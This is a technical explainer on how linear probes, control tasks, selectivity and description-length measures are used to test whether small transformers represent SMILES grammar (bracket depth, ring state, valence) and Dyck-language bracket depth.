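# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders for finding chemical and syntactic structure in small models

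## SMILES grammar and the hidden states of a small model

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are interpretability tools for finding out what a neural network represents internally. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector several times before producing an output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a known property from those vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits each vector into many parts, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that individual parts will match something a person can name.

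Checking linear probes and sparse autoencoders on a large chatbot is hard because nobody has an exact list of what the chatbot ought to represent. It is easier on small models trained on strict artificial notations. Strings that describe molecules and strings of matched brackets have both proved useful, and a short program can check whether either kind of string is correct. To write correct strings reliably, a model has to carry information that the current character does not show, such as which brackets are still open or how many more bonds an atom can form.

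### How SMILES writes a molecule

Chemists draw a molecule as atoms joined by lines that represent bonds. SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), which David Weininger devised in the 1980s, writes that drawing as a line of text. Daylight, the software company he co-founded, gives the rules in the *SMILES* chapter of its manual. C stands for carbon, N for nitrogen and O for oxygen. Neighboring atoms share a single bond unless a symbol between them marks a double bond (=) or a triple bond (#). For example, CCO is ethanol, a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, and C#N is hydrogen cyanide.

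Ethanol also has six hydrogen atoms, none of which appear in the string. Each element usually forms a fixed number of bonds, its valence: four for carbon, three for nitrogen, two for oxygen, one for fluorine. Software fills the unused bonds with hydrogen, so a lone C means methane, CH4. Depth-First's *Hydrogen Suppression in SMILES* (2020) explains that recovering the omitted hydrogens requires a valence model, a set of rules that assigns each atom its hydrogen count. Reading SMILES therefore requires counting bonds, even when the string contains only letters.

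Because molecules can branch but text is linear, SMILES encloses each branch in parentheses and attaches it to the atom on its left. In CC(=O)O, acetic acid, the second carbon is bonded to two oxygens, a double-bonded one inside the branch and another after it. Branches can follow one another or be nested.

To write a ring in SMILES, the writer breaks one of its bonds and puts the same digit after the two atoms at the break, so C1CCCCC1 is cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons. This always works because, as Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* notes, breaking one bond per ring can always leave a connected molecule with no rings. Once a ring has closed, its digit can be reused, as in O1CCCCC1N1CCCCC1, which uses the digit 1 for two separate rings. Whether a digit opens or closes a ring therefore depends on the earlier part of the string.

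Lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings such as benzene, c1ccccc1, where the bonding electrons spread around the ring instead of forming fixed single and double bonds. Square brackets enclose an atom written with extra information, such as the charge in [OH-]. They do not mark branches, and in the context of SMILES, "bracket" on its own will mean a parenthesis.

One molecule has many SMILES strings because a string can start at any atom and follow the branches in any order. CCO, OCC and C(O)C all represent ethanol. Software can use a fixed procedure to pick one of them, called the canonical string.

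### What makes a string valid

Most sequences of SMILES characters don't describe a molecule. *SMolLM* (Jindal and Ju, 2026) gives three conditions for a valid string: the brackets balance, the ring digits pair up, and every atom has a chemically possible valence. A single wrong character can break any of them. *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* by Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2020) demonstrates this on the drug MDMA, CNC(C)CC1=CC=C2C(=C1)OCO2. Replacing the earlier 2 with N leaves the later 2 without a partner. Replacing the last closing parenthesis with F leaves its branch unclosed. Replacing the first N with F gives a fluorine atom two bonds, when it can form only one. In that paper, only 9.9% of the strings made by one random change to MDMA were valid.

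Krenn and colleagues responded by designing SELFIES, a notation in which every string corresponds to a molecule. Jindal and Ju kept SMILES because it lacks this guarantee, so the model must learn the rules.

Balanced brackets and paired digits can be checked from the string alone, but which valences are possible depends partly on convention. The *SMILES* chapter allows nitromethane to be written either as CN(=O)=O, where nitrogen has five bonds, or as C[N+](=O)[O-], where it has four bonds and a charge. The documentation of partialsmiles, a Python library for checking SMILES, recommends against using the word "valid" for anything beyond syntax and suggests stating which program accepted a string instead.

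Valence is harder to define in aromatic rings. RDKit, the chemistry toolkit that Jindal and Ju use for their validity check, uses its own rules for aromaticity because chemists do not agree on a definition. According to the manual page for Debian's *Chemistry::OpenSMILES*, the community specification of SMILES does not settle the number of implicit hydrogens on aromatic atoms. A study of how well a model tracks valence therefore has to choose a valence table, and the choice matters most in aromatic rings.

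### Paracetamol, token by token

Language models process text in units called tokens. The SMILES string for paracetamol (acetaminophen) is CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1, and each of its 18 characters is one token.

Three quantities describe the state of a SMILES string read up to a given token. Bracket depth is the number of brackets still open. Ring state is the set of ring digits still open. Remaining valence is the number of further bonds an atom can form, given its element, charge and the bonds already written.

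*All SMILES Variational Autoencoder* (Alperstein, Cherkasov and Rolfe, 2019) describes a procedure for tracking all three. It puts brackets onto a stack, a last-in, first-out memory. For each ring digit, it keeps a switch that turns on at the digit's first appearance and off at its second. It also keeps a running total of each atom's bonds, storing the total on the stack during a branch and restoring it when the branch ends. The table applies this procedure to paracetamol and shows each value just after the token in that row.

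| Position | Token | Effect | Bracket depth | Ring state | Remaining valence, carbon at 2 | Remaining valence, nitrogen at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | first carbon | 0 | none | | |
| 2 | C | second carbon, single bond to the first | 0 | none | 3 | |
| 3 | ( | opens a branch | 1 | none | 3 | |
| 4 | = | starts a double bond | 1 | none | 1 | |
| 5 | O | oxygen at the end of the double bond | 1 | none | 1 | |
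| 6 | ) | closes the branch | 0 | none | 1 | |
| 7 | N | nitrogen, bonds to the carbon at 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | c | aromatic carbon, bonds to the nitrogen | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | opens ring 1 | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | c | aromatic carbon | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | c | aromatic carbon | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | c | aromatic carbon | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | ( | opens a branch | 1 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
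| 14 | O | oxygen, bonds to the carbon at 12 | 1 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | ) | closes the branch | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | c | aromatic carbon, bonds to the carbon at 12 | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 17 | c | aromatic carbon | 0 | 1 open | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | closes ring 1, joining 17 to 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |

The carbon at position 2 can form four bonds. It uses one for its neighbour, two for the double bond and one for the nitrogen. The nitrogen has one bond left, which a hydrogen fills. The oxygen at position 14 also has one of its two bonds left when it appears, and a hydrogen fills that too.

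Atoms that share a bond can lie far apart in the string. The nitrogen directly follows a closing bracket but attaches to a carbon five tokens back, and the bond that completes the ring joins atoms nine tokens apart. *Infusing Linguistic Knowledge of SMILES into Chemical Language Models* (Lee and Nam, 2022) parses this same molecule into a tree and attributes such gaps to the broken bond in each ring and the inserted branches, both described above.

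A model that looked only at the last few tokens would miss many of these links. The cheminformatics blogger baoilleach (2025), in *Release of partialsmiles v2.0*, built such a generator, which picks each token according to how often it followed the previous eight in a database of real molecules. At the standard setting, 230 of the 1,000 strings it produced were valid, which gives a rough idea of how much a model can get right from local patterns alone.

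SMILES strings suit interpretability research because a parser, a program that works through a string by the rules of its grammar, can compute the exact label at every token. Researchers can therefore label a million tokens as easily as a hundred, with no hand annotation. The parser partialsmiles can take any opening fragment of a string and check whether some continuation could still be acceptable. Since version 2.0, it also returns the parser's full state. No program computes the exact tone or topic of an English sentence after each word.

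However, the labels describe the string and don't always describe the molecule. If paracetamol is written from the other end, as Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1, the carbonyl carbon moves from depth 0 in the table to depth 1. A model that tracks bracket depth has therefore learned something about the notation. Remaining valence is closer to chemistry, although it also changes as the model reads the string.

### Dyck languages

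Researchers use Dyck languages to study bracket matching without the chemistry. A Dyck language is the set of all correctly matched strings of one or more kinds of bracket. Dyck-1 has one kind and Dyck-2 has two, such as round and square. The string ([]) belongs to Dyck-2, but ([)] does not, even though it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Deleting everything except the parentheses from any valid SMILES string with branches, such as the one for paracetamol, leaves a Dyck-1 string.

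Ring digits do not follow this pattern, since their pairs can cross. Cubane, a cube of eight carbons, can be written C12C3C4C1C5C4C3C25, where ring 1 closes while rings 2, 3 and 4 are still open. Tracking brackets requires a stack, whereas tracking ring digits requires a separate record of whether each digit is open. A result about Dyck strings therefore applies much more directly to SMILES branches than to rings.

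*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) generates Dyck-2 strings by a random walk that opens a bracket with probability 0.55 and otherwise closes one. The walk never goes deeper than ten brackets and always leaves room to close every open bracket. The label at each token is the bracket depth. Jiang points out that depth gives the size of the stack but not its contents. For example, ([ and [( both have depth 2 but require different closing brackets next. A model that represented only depth could predict when a Dyck-2 string is allowed to end, but not which closing bracket is correct.

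### Hidden states and directions

A transformer, the usual design for language models, first looks up a vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a series of layers, also called blocks. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors. Attention usually consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different tokens.

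A hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. In a model that generates text from left to right, the hidden state at position 7 of the paracetamol string depends only on tokens 1 to 7. A parser computes the labels at position 7 from the same seven tokens.

The entries of a hidden state seldom mean anything one by one, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector w of the same width as the hidden state h, usually scaled to length 1. The position of h along w is the dot product

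w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

where d is the width. A property lies along w when this one number goes up and down with the property.

In a made-up model of width 2, suppose the hidden states at depths 0, 1 and 2 are (2, −1.5), (−1, 2) and (2, 1). Neither entry rises steadily with depth, but the dot products with the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) are 0, 1 and 2, which equal the depth. Real hidden states scatter around such values. A model may need several directions for a property made up of separate yes-or-no facts, such as ring state, for instance one per ring digit. There can also be more directions than entries in the hidden state if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

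### Three sets of models

Jindal and Ju built SMolLM in two sizes, one with 53,000 parameters and a width of 64, and the other with 206,000 parameters and a width of 128. Each is a single transformer block with four attention heads that runs eight times in a row (eight "passes"). They trained SMolLM to predict the next character in SMILES strings from ZINC-250K, a collection of 249,455 drug-like molecules, with ten randomly ordered strings for each molecule.

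In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) study a 25-million-parameter transformer with six layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 512. It was trained to predict the next token on about 244 million molecules from ZINC20, a database of commercially available compounds. The training data included only the canonical SMILES string for each molecule.

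Jiang uses four-layer models of width 128, including a transformer with about 827,000 parameters and several recurrent networks, which process a string one token at a time and carry a running state forward. For the bracket task, Jiang trains each model on 50,000 Dyck-2 strings of 40 tokens to output the bracket depth at every position rather than the next token.

### Readable, computed and used

Finding a direction along which SMolLM's hidden states vary with bracket depth can support three claims of very different strength.

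The weakest claim is that depth is readable, meaning that some simple function of the hidden state predicts it, even on strings that weren't used to choose the function. A stronger claim is that the model computed depth, using steps learned in training that work it out from the tokens. A property can be readable without any such steps. For example, the hidden state at an opening bracket contains the identity of that token from the start, which is enough to show that the depth is at least 1 without any counting. Depth is also the number of openings minus closings, so a network that only pools its input may already make much of it readable.

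The third claim is that the model uses the depth recorded in its hidden state, so changing that record would change its output. At position 14 of paracetamol, the depth is 1 and the next token is a closing bracket. If the model uses this depth, changing it to 0 in the hidden state should make a closing bracket much less likely. But short branches such as (=O) and (O) are so common in drug-like molecules that a model could memorize when to close them without using depth, even if a probe can read depth perfectly. A model may also use a quantity that it stores nonlinearly, which a linear probe will miss.

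If a probe predicts a property well on new strings, the property is readable from the hidden state. To show that the model computed the property, the researcher has to compare the probe's results with what the tokens alone, or an untrained network, would have given. To show that the model uses it, as Jiang argues, the researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state while the model runs and measuring what happens to the output.

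What a model was trained to do also affects how much a researcher has to prove. Jiang's models were trained to output depth, so one that does so accurately on new strings clearly computes it, and the open questions are in which layer and in what form. SMolLM and the model of Varadi and colleagues were trained without labels for depth, ring state or valence. If either model learned to represent any of these, it was because doing so helped predict the next token.

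## How a linear probe is trained and how its own capacity is measured

To train a linear probe, the researcher freezes the model's weights and then fits the probe to the model's hidden states. Good predictions on new strings mean little if the probe could have done as well by guessing the most common label or by memorizing.

### Fitting the probe

The researcher runs a sample of strings through the model and saves the hidden state of every token after each layer. A parser labels the same tokens. Each hidden state and its label form one training example, and each layer gets its own probe.

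Some examples have to be kept back for testing, and all the examples from one molecule should go in the same set, either training or test. Positions 10, 11 and 12 of paracetamol all hold an aromatic carbon in an open ring, so their hidden states are probably similar. If 10 and 12 were in the training set and 11 in the test set, the probe could get 11 right just by recognizing the molecule. The same rule applies when the sample contains several strings for one molecule, as SMolLM's training data does. Splitting by molecule takes almost no extra work, though its effect on accuracy can be small. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, keeping related examples together changed probe accuracy by less than two percentage points.

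Jiang gives an unusually complete recipe for the later steps. After an 80/20 split by string, Jiang standardizes each entry of the hidden state h by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

z = (h − μ) / σ

The means and standard deviations come from the training strings only, so nothing about the test strings leaks into the probe.

The probe itself is a multinomial logistic regression. For each possible label k it has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k, which give the label a score, w_k · z + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

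p(y = k | z) = exp(w_k · z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j)

With three labels and scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training looks for the weights that minimize a loss over the n training examples:

Loss = −(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | z_i) + (λ/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

The first part of the loss is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data.

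The strength of that penalty, λ, can change the conclusion. Jiang's software sets λ through a parameter C, with λ = 1/(nC). In the hardest case, with 64,000 training examples and 11 labels, Jiang chose C = 1. Setting C to 1/n, so that λ = 1, cut accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418. Anyone who tried only that value would have concluded that the layer hardly represented the property. Jiang also discards any result where fitting stopped before converging.

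The researcher scores the probe by taking its most probable label for each token in the held-out strings and counting how many are correct. The fitted weights also give directions of the kind described earlier. These weights apply to z, so the researcher must divide each one by the matching σ to get a direction in the original hidden state.

### Why accuracy can mislead

In the paracetamol string, 13 of the 18 tokens are at bracket depth 0 and five are at depth 1. A predictor that always outputs 0 is therefore right 72% of the time. Probe accuracy means little unless it is compared with this majority-class baseline.

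Balanced accuracy deals with the same problem by computing the accuracy for each label separately and then averaging:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ_k (correct predictions for label k / tokens with label k)

where K is the number of labels. The predictor that always answers 0 gets 100% of the depth-0 tokens and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A better predictor that gets all 13 depth-0 tokens and three of the five depth-1 tokens has an ordinary accuracy of 89% and a balanced accuracy of 80%.

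Real datasets can be much more lopsided than this. Jiang also probed models for bracket counts in Python code. Only seven of the 16 possible values occurred in a sample of 2,000 pieces of code, and the two measures differed by as much as 0.55. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 to tell whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The probe was right 81.2% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would be right 78.3% of the time.

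A researcher can also correct for skewed labels during training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a class-balanced loss, which gives more weight to examples with rare labels. This helps the probe learn those labels, though balanced accuracy is still the better way to score it.

### The valence probe

Varadi and colleagues applied this method to remaining valence, with labels from 0 to 4. They trained one multinomial logistic regression for each of their transformer's six layers.

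| Layer | Probe accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.36% | 80.78–81.78 |
| 1 | 97.17% | 97.08–97.37 |
| 2 | 98.96% | 98.78–99.07 |
| 3 | 99.08% | 99.03–99.14 |
| 4 | 98.85% | 98.74–99.02 |
| 5 | 97.38% | 97.28–97.51 |

Varadi and colleagues compare this probe's results only between layers. They report no majority-class baseline, balanced accuracy or control task, and no comparison with the current token alone or with an untrained network. They split the transformer's data by scaffold, a molecule's core of rings and linkers, but do not say how they split the probe's examples.

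Comparing layers is still informative because all six probes predict the same property and are the same size. Each has 2,565 adjustable numbers, since each of the five labels needs an offset and 512 weights, one per entry in the hidden state. Skewed labels and probe size cannot explain why the error rate falls from 18.6% at layer 0 to 0.9% at layer 3, so something in the hidden states must make the label easier to read at layer 3.

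The 99.08% accuracy is harder to judge in absolute terms. A label of 4 fits a neutral carbon with no bonds written yet, normally the first atom in the string, so it should be fairly rare. If it applied to 2% of the examples and all the probe's errors fell on those, the probe would be wrong on 46% of them and its balanced accuracy would be about 91%. The real errors may well be spread more evenly, but we can't tell from overall accuracy.

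The narrow confidence interval means that another sample of molecules would probably give a similar accuracy, but it doesn't identify what information the probe relies on. Varadi and colleagues take the stability of the result as a sign that the model encodes valence constraints deterministically, which the accuracy alone doesn't establish. Their own discussion of limitations allows that the probe may be detecting accessible statistical patterns. They also tested whether the model uses the information by pushing hidden states along a direction taken from the layer-3 probe.

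### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its success may come from that training. For instance, it might memorize the label that usually goes with each token. To measure how much a probe can achieve this way, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on a second task with random labels (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019).

For their real task, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in English sentences from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They used 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a conjunction in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its hidden state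 and memorizing its tag.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that can also learn nonlinear relationships. The perceptrons in this table have one intermediate layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
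| Perceptron, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on part-of-speech tagging. On random tags, the large perceptron scores more than 20 points higher than the linear probe, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe has this problem too, since it still gets 71.2% of random tags right. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller intermediate layers, stronger weight penalties and fewer training examples could all raise selectivity, although none did so at every setting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

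Selectivity can be low even when the information is present. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed language models for a word's inflection, such as past tense, and its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the dictionary form, even where accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0. Their control task gave each word form a random label. The word form also nearly determines the dictionary form, so the real task and the control were bound to be similar in difficulty. A probe for an atom's element in SMILES would also have low selectivity, because the token gives the element directly.

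### A control task for ring state

Hewitt and Liang's exact control task would not work for SMILES, because molecule strings use only a few dozen distinct tokens, while English has many thousands of words. When there are fewer distinct tokens than entries in the hidden state, a linear probe can usually learn any assignment of labels to tokens. Even the smaller SMolLM has hidden states of 64 entries. If a layer still identifies the current token, control accuracy will be close to 100%, and selectivity will be around zero even for a model that tracks rings perfectly.

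The researcher can solve this by basing the random labels on something with more variety, such as the last four tokens. For every four-token sequence in the data, such as `(O)c`, the researcher draws a random ring state in proportion to the real ring states' frequencies, then gives that label to the sequence's last token wherever the sequence appears in the training and test strings. A probe is then trained on these labels with the same settings as the real one. Its accuracy shows how accurate the real probe could be by memorizing local patterns.

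The control probe can use what it memorized only if sequences from training recur in the test strings. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the training and test sets for the tasks on short word sequences had no sequences in common. The control probe could not predict the unseen sequences and got a negative R², which means it did worse than always predicting the average. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so the negative R² made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

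Another approach is to shuffle the real labels, and it matters whether whole sequences or single labels are moved. The table shows the ring state for each token of paracetamol, with 1 for an open ring and 0 for none. The second row uses the whole label sequence from another molecule with 18 tokens, 5-phenylpentanoic acid (c1ccccc1CCCCC(=O)O). The third row has paracetamol's own labels shuffled among its tokens.

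| Labels | Tokens 1 to 18 |
|---|---|
| Real | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Whole sequence from another string | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Shuffled token by token | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 |

Shuffling labels token by token preserves only how often each label occurs, so any probe, whatever its capacity, will score near chance on new strings. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this kind of check on a task with three labels and 13 language models. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels, and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled ones. The check helps catch mistakes in the procedure, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorize, because memorizing shuffled labels does not help on the test set.

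Moving whole label sequences between strings preserves more structure than shuffling labels token by token. Real rings stay open for a run of tokens and are less likely to be open at the very start of a string, and the moved labels keep both patterns. A probe that can decode a token's position from its hidden state can therefore still do better than chance. Moving whole sequences also exposes a bad split between training and test data. If neighbouring tokens from one string end up in both sets, a probe may identify the string and reuse the labels it has memorized, since the moved labels also come in runs. Token-by-token shuffling would hide this problem. Because SMILES strings differ in length, the researcher should exchange labels between strings with the same number of tokens.

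Jiang ran the whole-sequence check on Dyck-2 strings, which are all 40 tokens long. Across ten shuffles and three training runs of each model, the average control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432. Predicting depth from position alone gives 0.2423, practically the same. The real probe reached 1.000, so its selectivity was about 0.76.

Position helps this much because every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth and the number of tokens are always both odd or both even. This rules out about half of the 11 possible depths at any position. Jiang's check shows that the real probe relies on much more than position. However, the moved labels are unrelated to the brackets in the test strings, so the check cannot show whether the probe relies on simple cues from those brackets, such as how many have opened and closed.

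*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that separate these effects more cleanly. The first assigns the same random label to every hidden state at a given position, so a probe can succeed by recovering the position and remembering its label. The second shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often each label occurs there. For ring state, the first would measure how easily a probe can memorize a label for each position, and the second how well it can predict the labels from their real frequencies at each position. Neither replaces the control based on four-token sequences.

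### What control accuracy measures

Selectivity is supposed to separate what the hidden states contain from what the probe learned on its own. Li and colleagues objected that control accuracy also depends on the hidden states. They repeated the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random copy, while a perceptron's was 69.6% and 45.7%. The probes were the same, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

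A probe has to identify a word before it can recall the word's random tag, and some hidden states make words easier to identify than others. This complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. If so, the second layer's higher selectivity may partly reflect a loss of information about word identity rather than a better encoding of grammar.

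The same problem would arise with a control task for the valence probe. The last few tokens might be easier to identify from layer 3 than from layer 0, which would help a probe memorize common fragments as well as read a valence the model had computed. A control task at each layer would help distinguish memorizing from reading, but only if the researcher reported the accuracy on each task as well as the difference between them.

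In some settings the objection makes little practical difference. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracked probes through the training of Pythia, a family of language models, and found that control scores hardly changed. So for many properties, the selectivity curve was the real accuracy curve shifted down, and the two measures led to similar conclusions about when properties became readable.

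### Measuring effort with description length

A probe's accuracy on a large training set does not measure how difficult the labels were to learn from the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that difficulty in bits. In its setup, a sender has both the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, which is small if the labels follow from the hidden states by a simple rule.

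In the version called online coding, the labels go out in blocks, and sender and receiver train identical probes along the way. Nobody has a probe for the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train a probe on that block and use it to encode the second. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

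L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | x from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, x stands for the hidden states, y for the labels, and p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first t_i examples. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Voita and Titov used blocks that ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%.

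As a made-up example, suppose each of 1,600 tokens has a label for whether ring 1 is open. Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,600 bits. A probe on one layer performs at chance for the first 100 examples, then gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 1,500 take about 22, for a total of about 122. A probe on another layer performs at chance for the first 800 examples and then does just as well, so its total is about 812 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the ring state is much easier to learn from the first of these layers.

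Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks, using a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative, but the real tags still take far fewer bits. A large probe can eventually memorize a random tag for every word, and description length reflects how many examples it needs to do so.

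Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, so a more complicated probe makes the code longer. At layer 1 it gave 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control, similar to the online code's results. Online coding is easier to adopt because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times. For molecule strings, each block should contain whole molecules, for the same reason the test set should.

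The objection about representations also applies to description length, because the control task's code length rises from 302 to 717 kilobits between layers 0 and 2 even though the random tags stay the same. Neither a short code nor high accuracy proves that the model computed the property.

### Linear or nonlinear probes

The argument for nonlinear probes is that a model need not store a property along a straight direction. Suppose a hidden state has one direction for ring 1 and another for ring 2, each with the value 1 when the ring is open and 0 when it is closed. A linear probe can tell whether ring 1 is open, but not whether exactly one ring is open, because no straight line separates the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A small multilayer perceptron can make this distinction. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence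 that the property is absent.

But a powerful enough probe can calculate the ring state itself. If the hidden state preserves the whole string so far, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to parse SMILES, even if the model never had. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites a broader result from Sutter and colleagues (2025). They found that with a complex enough mapping, a researcher can match even a randomly initialized network to a chosen account of how it works. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and reporting control tasks.

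In recent measurements, Li and Subramani found that linear probes were usually more selective than perceptrons. For dictionary forms, the perceptrons were more accurate but less selective, which suggests that some of their extra accuracy came from memorizing. For this reason, *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of how language models represent word meaning, uses only linear probes and takes selectivity as its main measure.

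Another reason to start with a linear probe is that each part of a transformer begins by applying linear operations to a normalized hidden state, so the next layer can easily pick up a property that lies along a direction. The model may need several more steps before it can use a property that only a large perceptron can recover.

Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advise training probes of varying complexity and tracking both accuracy and selectivity. If accuracy keeps rising while selectivity falls, the more complex probes are probably memorizing. For linear probes, they vary complexity by penalizing the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, which tends to grow with the number of separate directions the probe uses.

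Jiang compared linear probes with perceptrons on the bracket task. At the transformer's first layer, the linear probe reached 99.21% and the perceptron 99.96%, so the linear probe could find almost everything the perceptron could. In Mamba, a recurrent design, the perceptron was ahead by about six percentage points at the first layer, but the linear probe reached 99.94% by the second. Mamba apparently holds some of the depth information in a nonlinear form at first, so a linear probe on the first layer alone would have underestimated how much of that information was there.

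## Shortcuts: what token counts and untrained networks already give a probe

Jiang's control task left open whether the depth probe relied on simple information that almost any network represents, such as the number of brackets opened and closed. A shortcut baseline checks for this directly, using a predictor given only simple cues such as the current token, the position or the token counts. An untrained baseline repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights.

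Jiang found a shortcut in a base-4 arithmetic task while testing a theory about how early different tasks become readable in a network. The model has to keep track of carries in this task, and Jiang predicted a readability score below 0.50, but the transformer scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.996. A probe given only the current column of digits scored 0.876, so predicting the label required very little memory of earlier columns.

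### Bracket depth is a count

Bracket depth rises by one at each opening bracket, falls by one at each closing bracket and stays the same at every other token. Starting from zero and adding up these steps gives the depth after t tokens:

d_t = O_t − C_t

where O_t and C_t are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first t tokens. Jiang checked this against 17,844 positions in the generated strings and found no exceptions. At position 14 of paracetamol, for example, two brackets have opened and one has closed, so the depth is 1.

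Depth is therefore a linear function of the token counts. If c_t lists how often each token has appeared, then d_t = a · c_t, where a has 1 for the opening bracket, −1 for the closing bracket and 0 for everything else. Any hidden state that encodes the counts linearly also has a direction for depth.

A linear probe can recover exact labels from that single direction, without any other information about the brackets. It can give label k the score kd − k²/2, where d is the value along the direction. This score equals (d² − (d − k)²)/2, so it is largest when k = d.

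Attention can put the counts into the hidden state without any training. A head that attends equally to the first t tokens outputs the average of their vectors, which is the sum of each distinct token's vector weighted by its count divided by t. Small random weights make attention nearly even, so an untrained transformer computes roughly this average. A probe on the result would most easily find d_t/t, which is enough to determine whether any bracket is open. Getting the exact depth is harder because the probe would have to multiply by the position, t.

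Jiang's trained transformer works in much the same way. In its first layer, all four heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, with a slight preference for recent ones, and the feed-forward network then extracts the depth. No head specializes in brackets. Counting is a good solution here because Jiang trained the model to output depth.

A shortcut for the probe may also be the method the model uses. A perfect depth score is consistent with a model that counts brackets or one that keeps a stack. SMILES has one kind of branch bracket, so a model can balance its branches by counting alone, but it needs more than a count to determine which atom the next bond attaches to.

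### Ring state and remaining valence

The same reasoning applies to ring state and remaining valence, but this is inferred from the rules of SMILES, not measured.

Ring 1 is open if the digit 1 has appeared an odd number of times, so the counts fully determine the ring state, but not linearly. The ring is closed at a count of 0, open at 1, and closed again at 2, so no single threshold on the count separates open from closed. An untrained network should therefore help a linear probe less with ring state than with depth.

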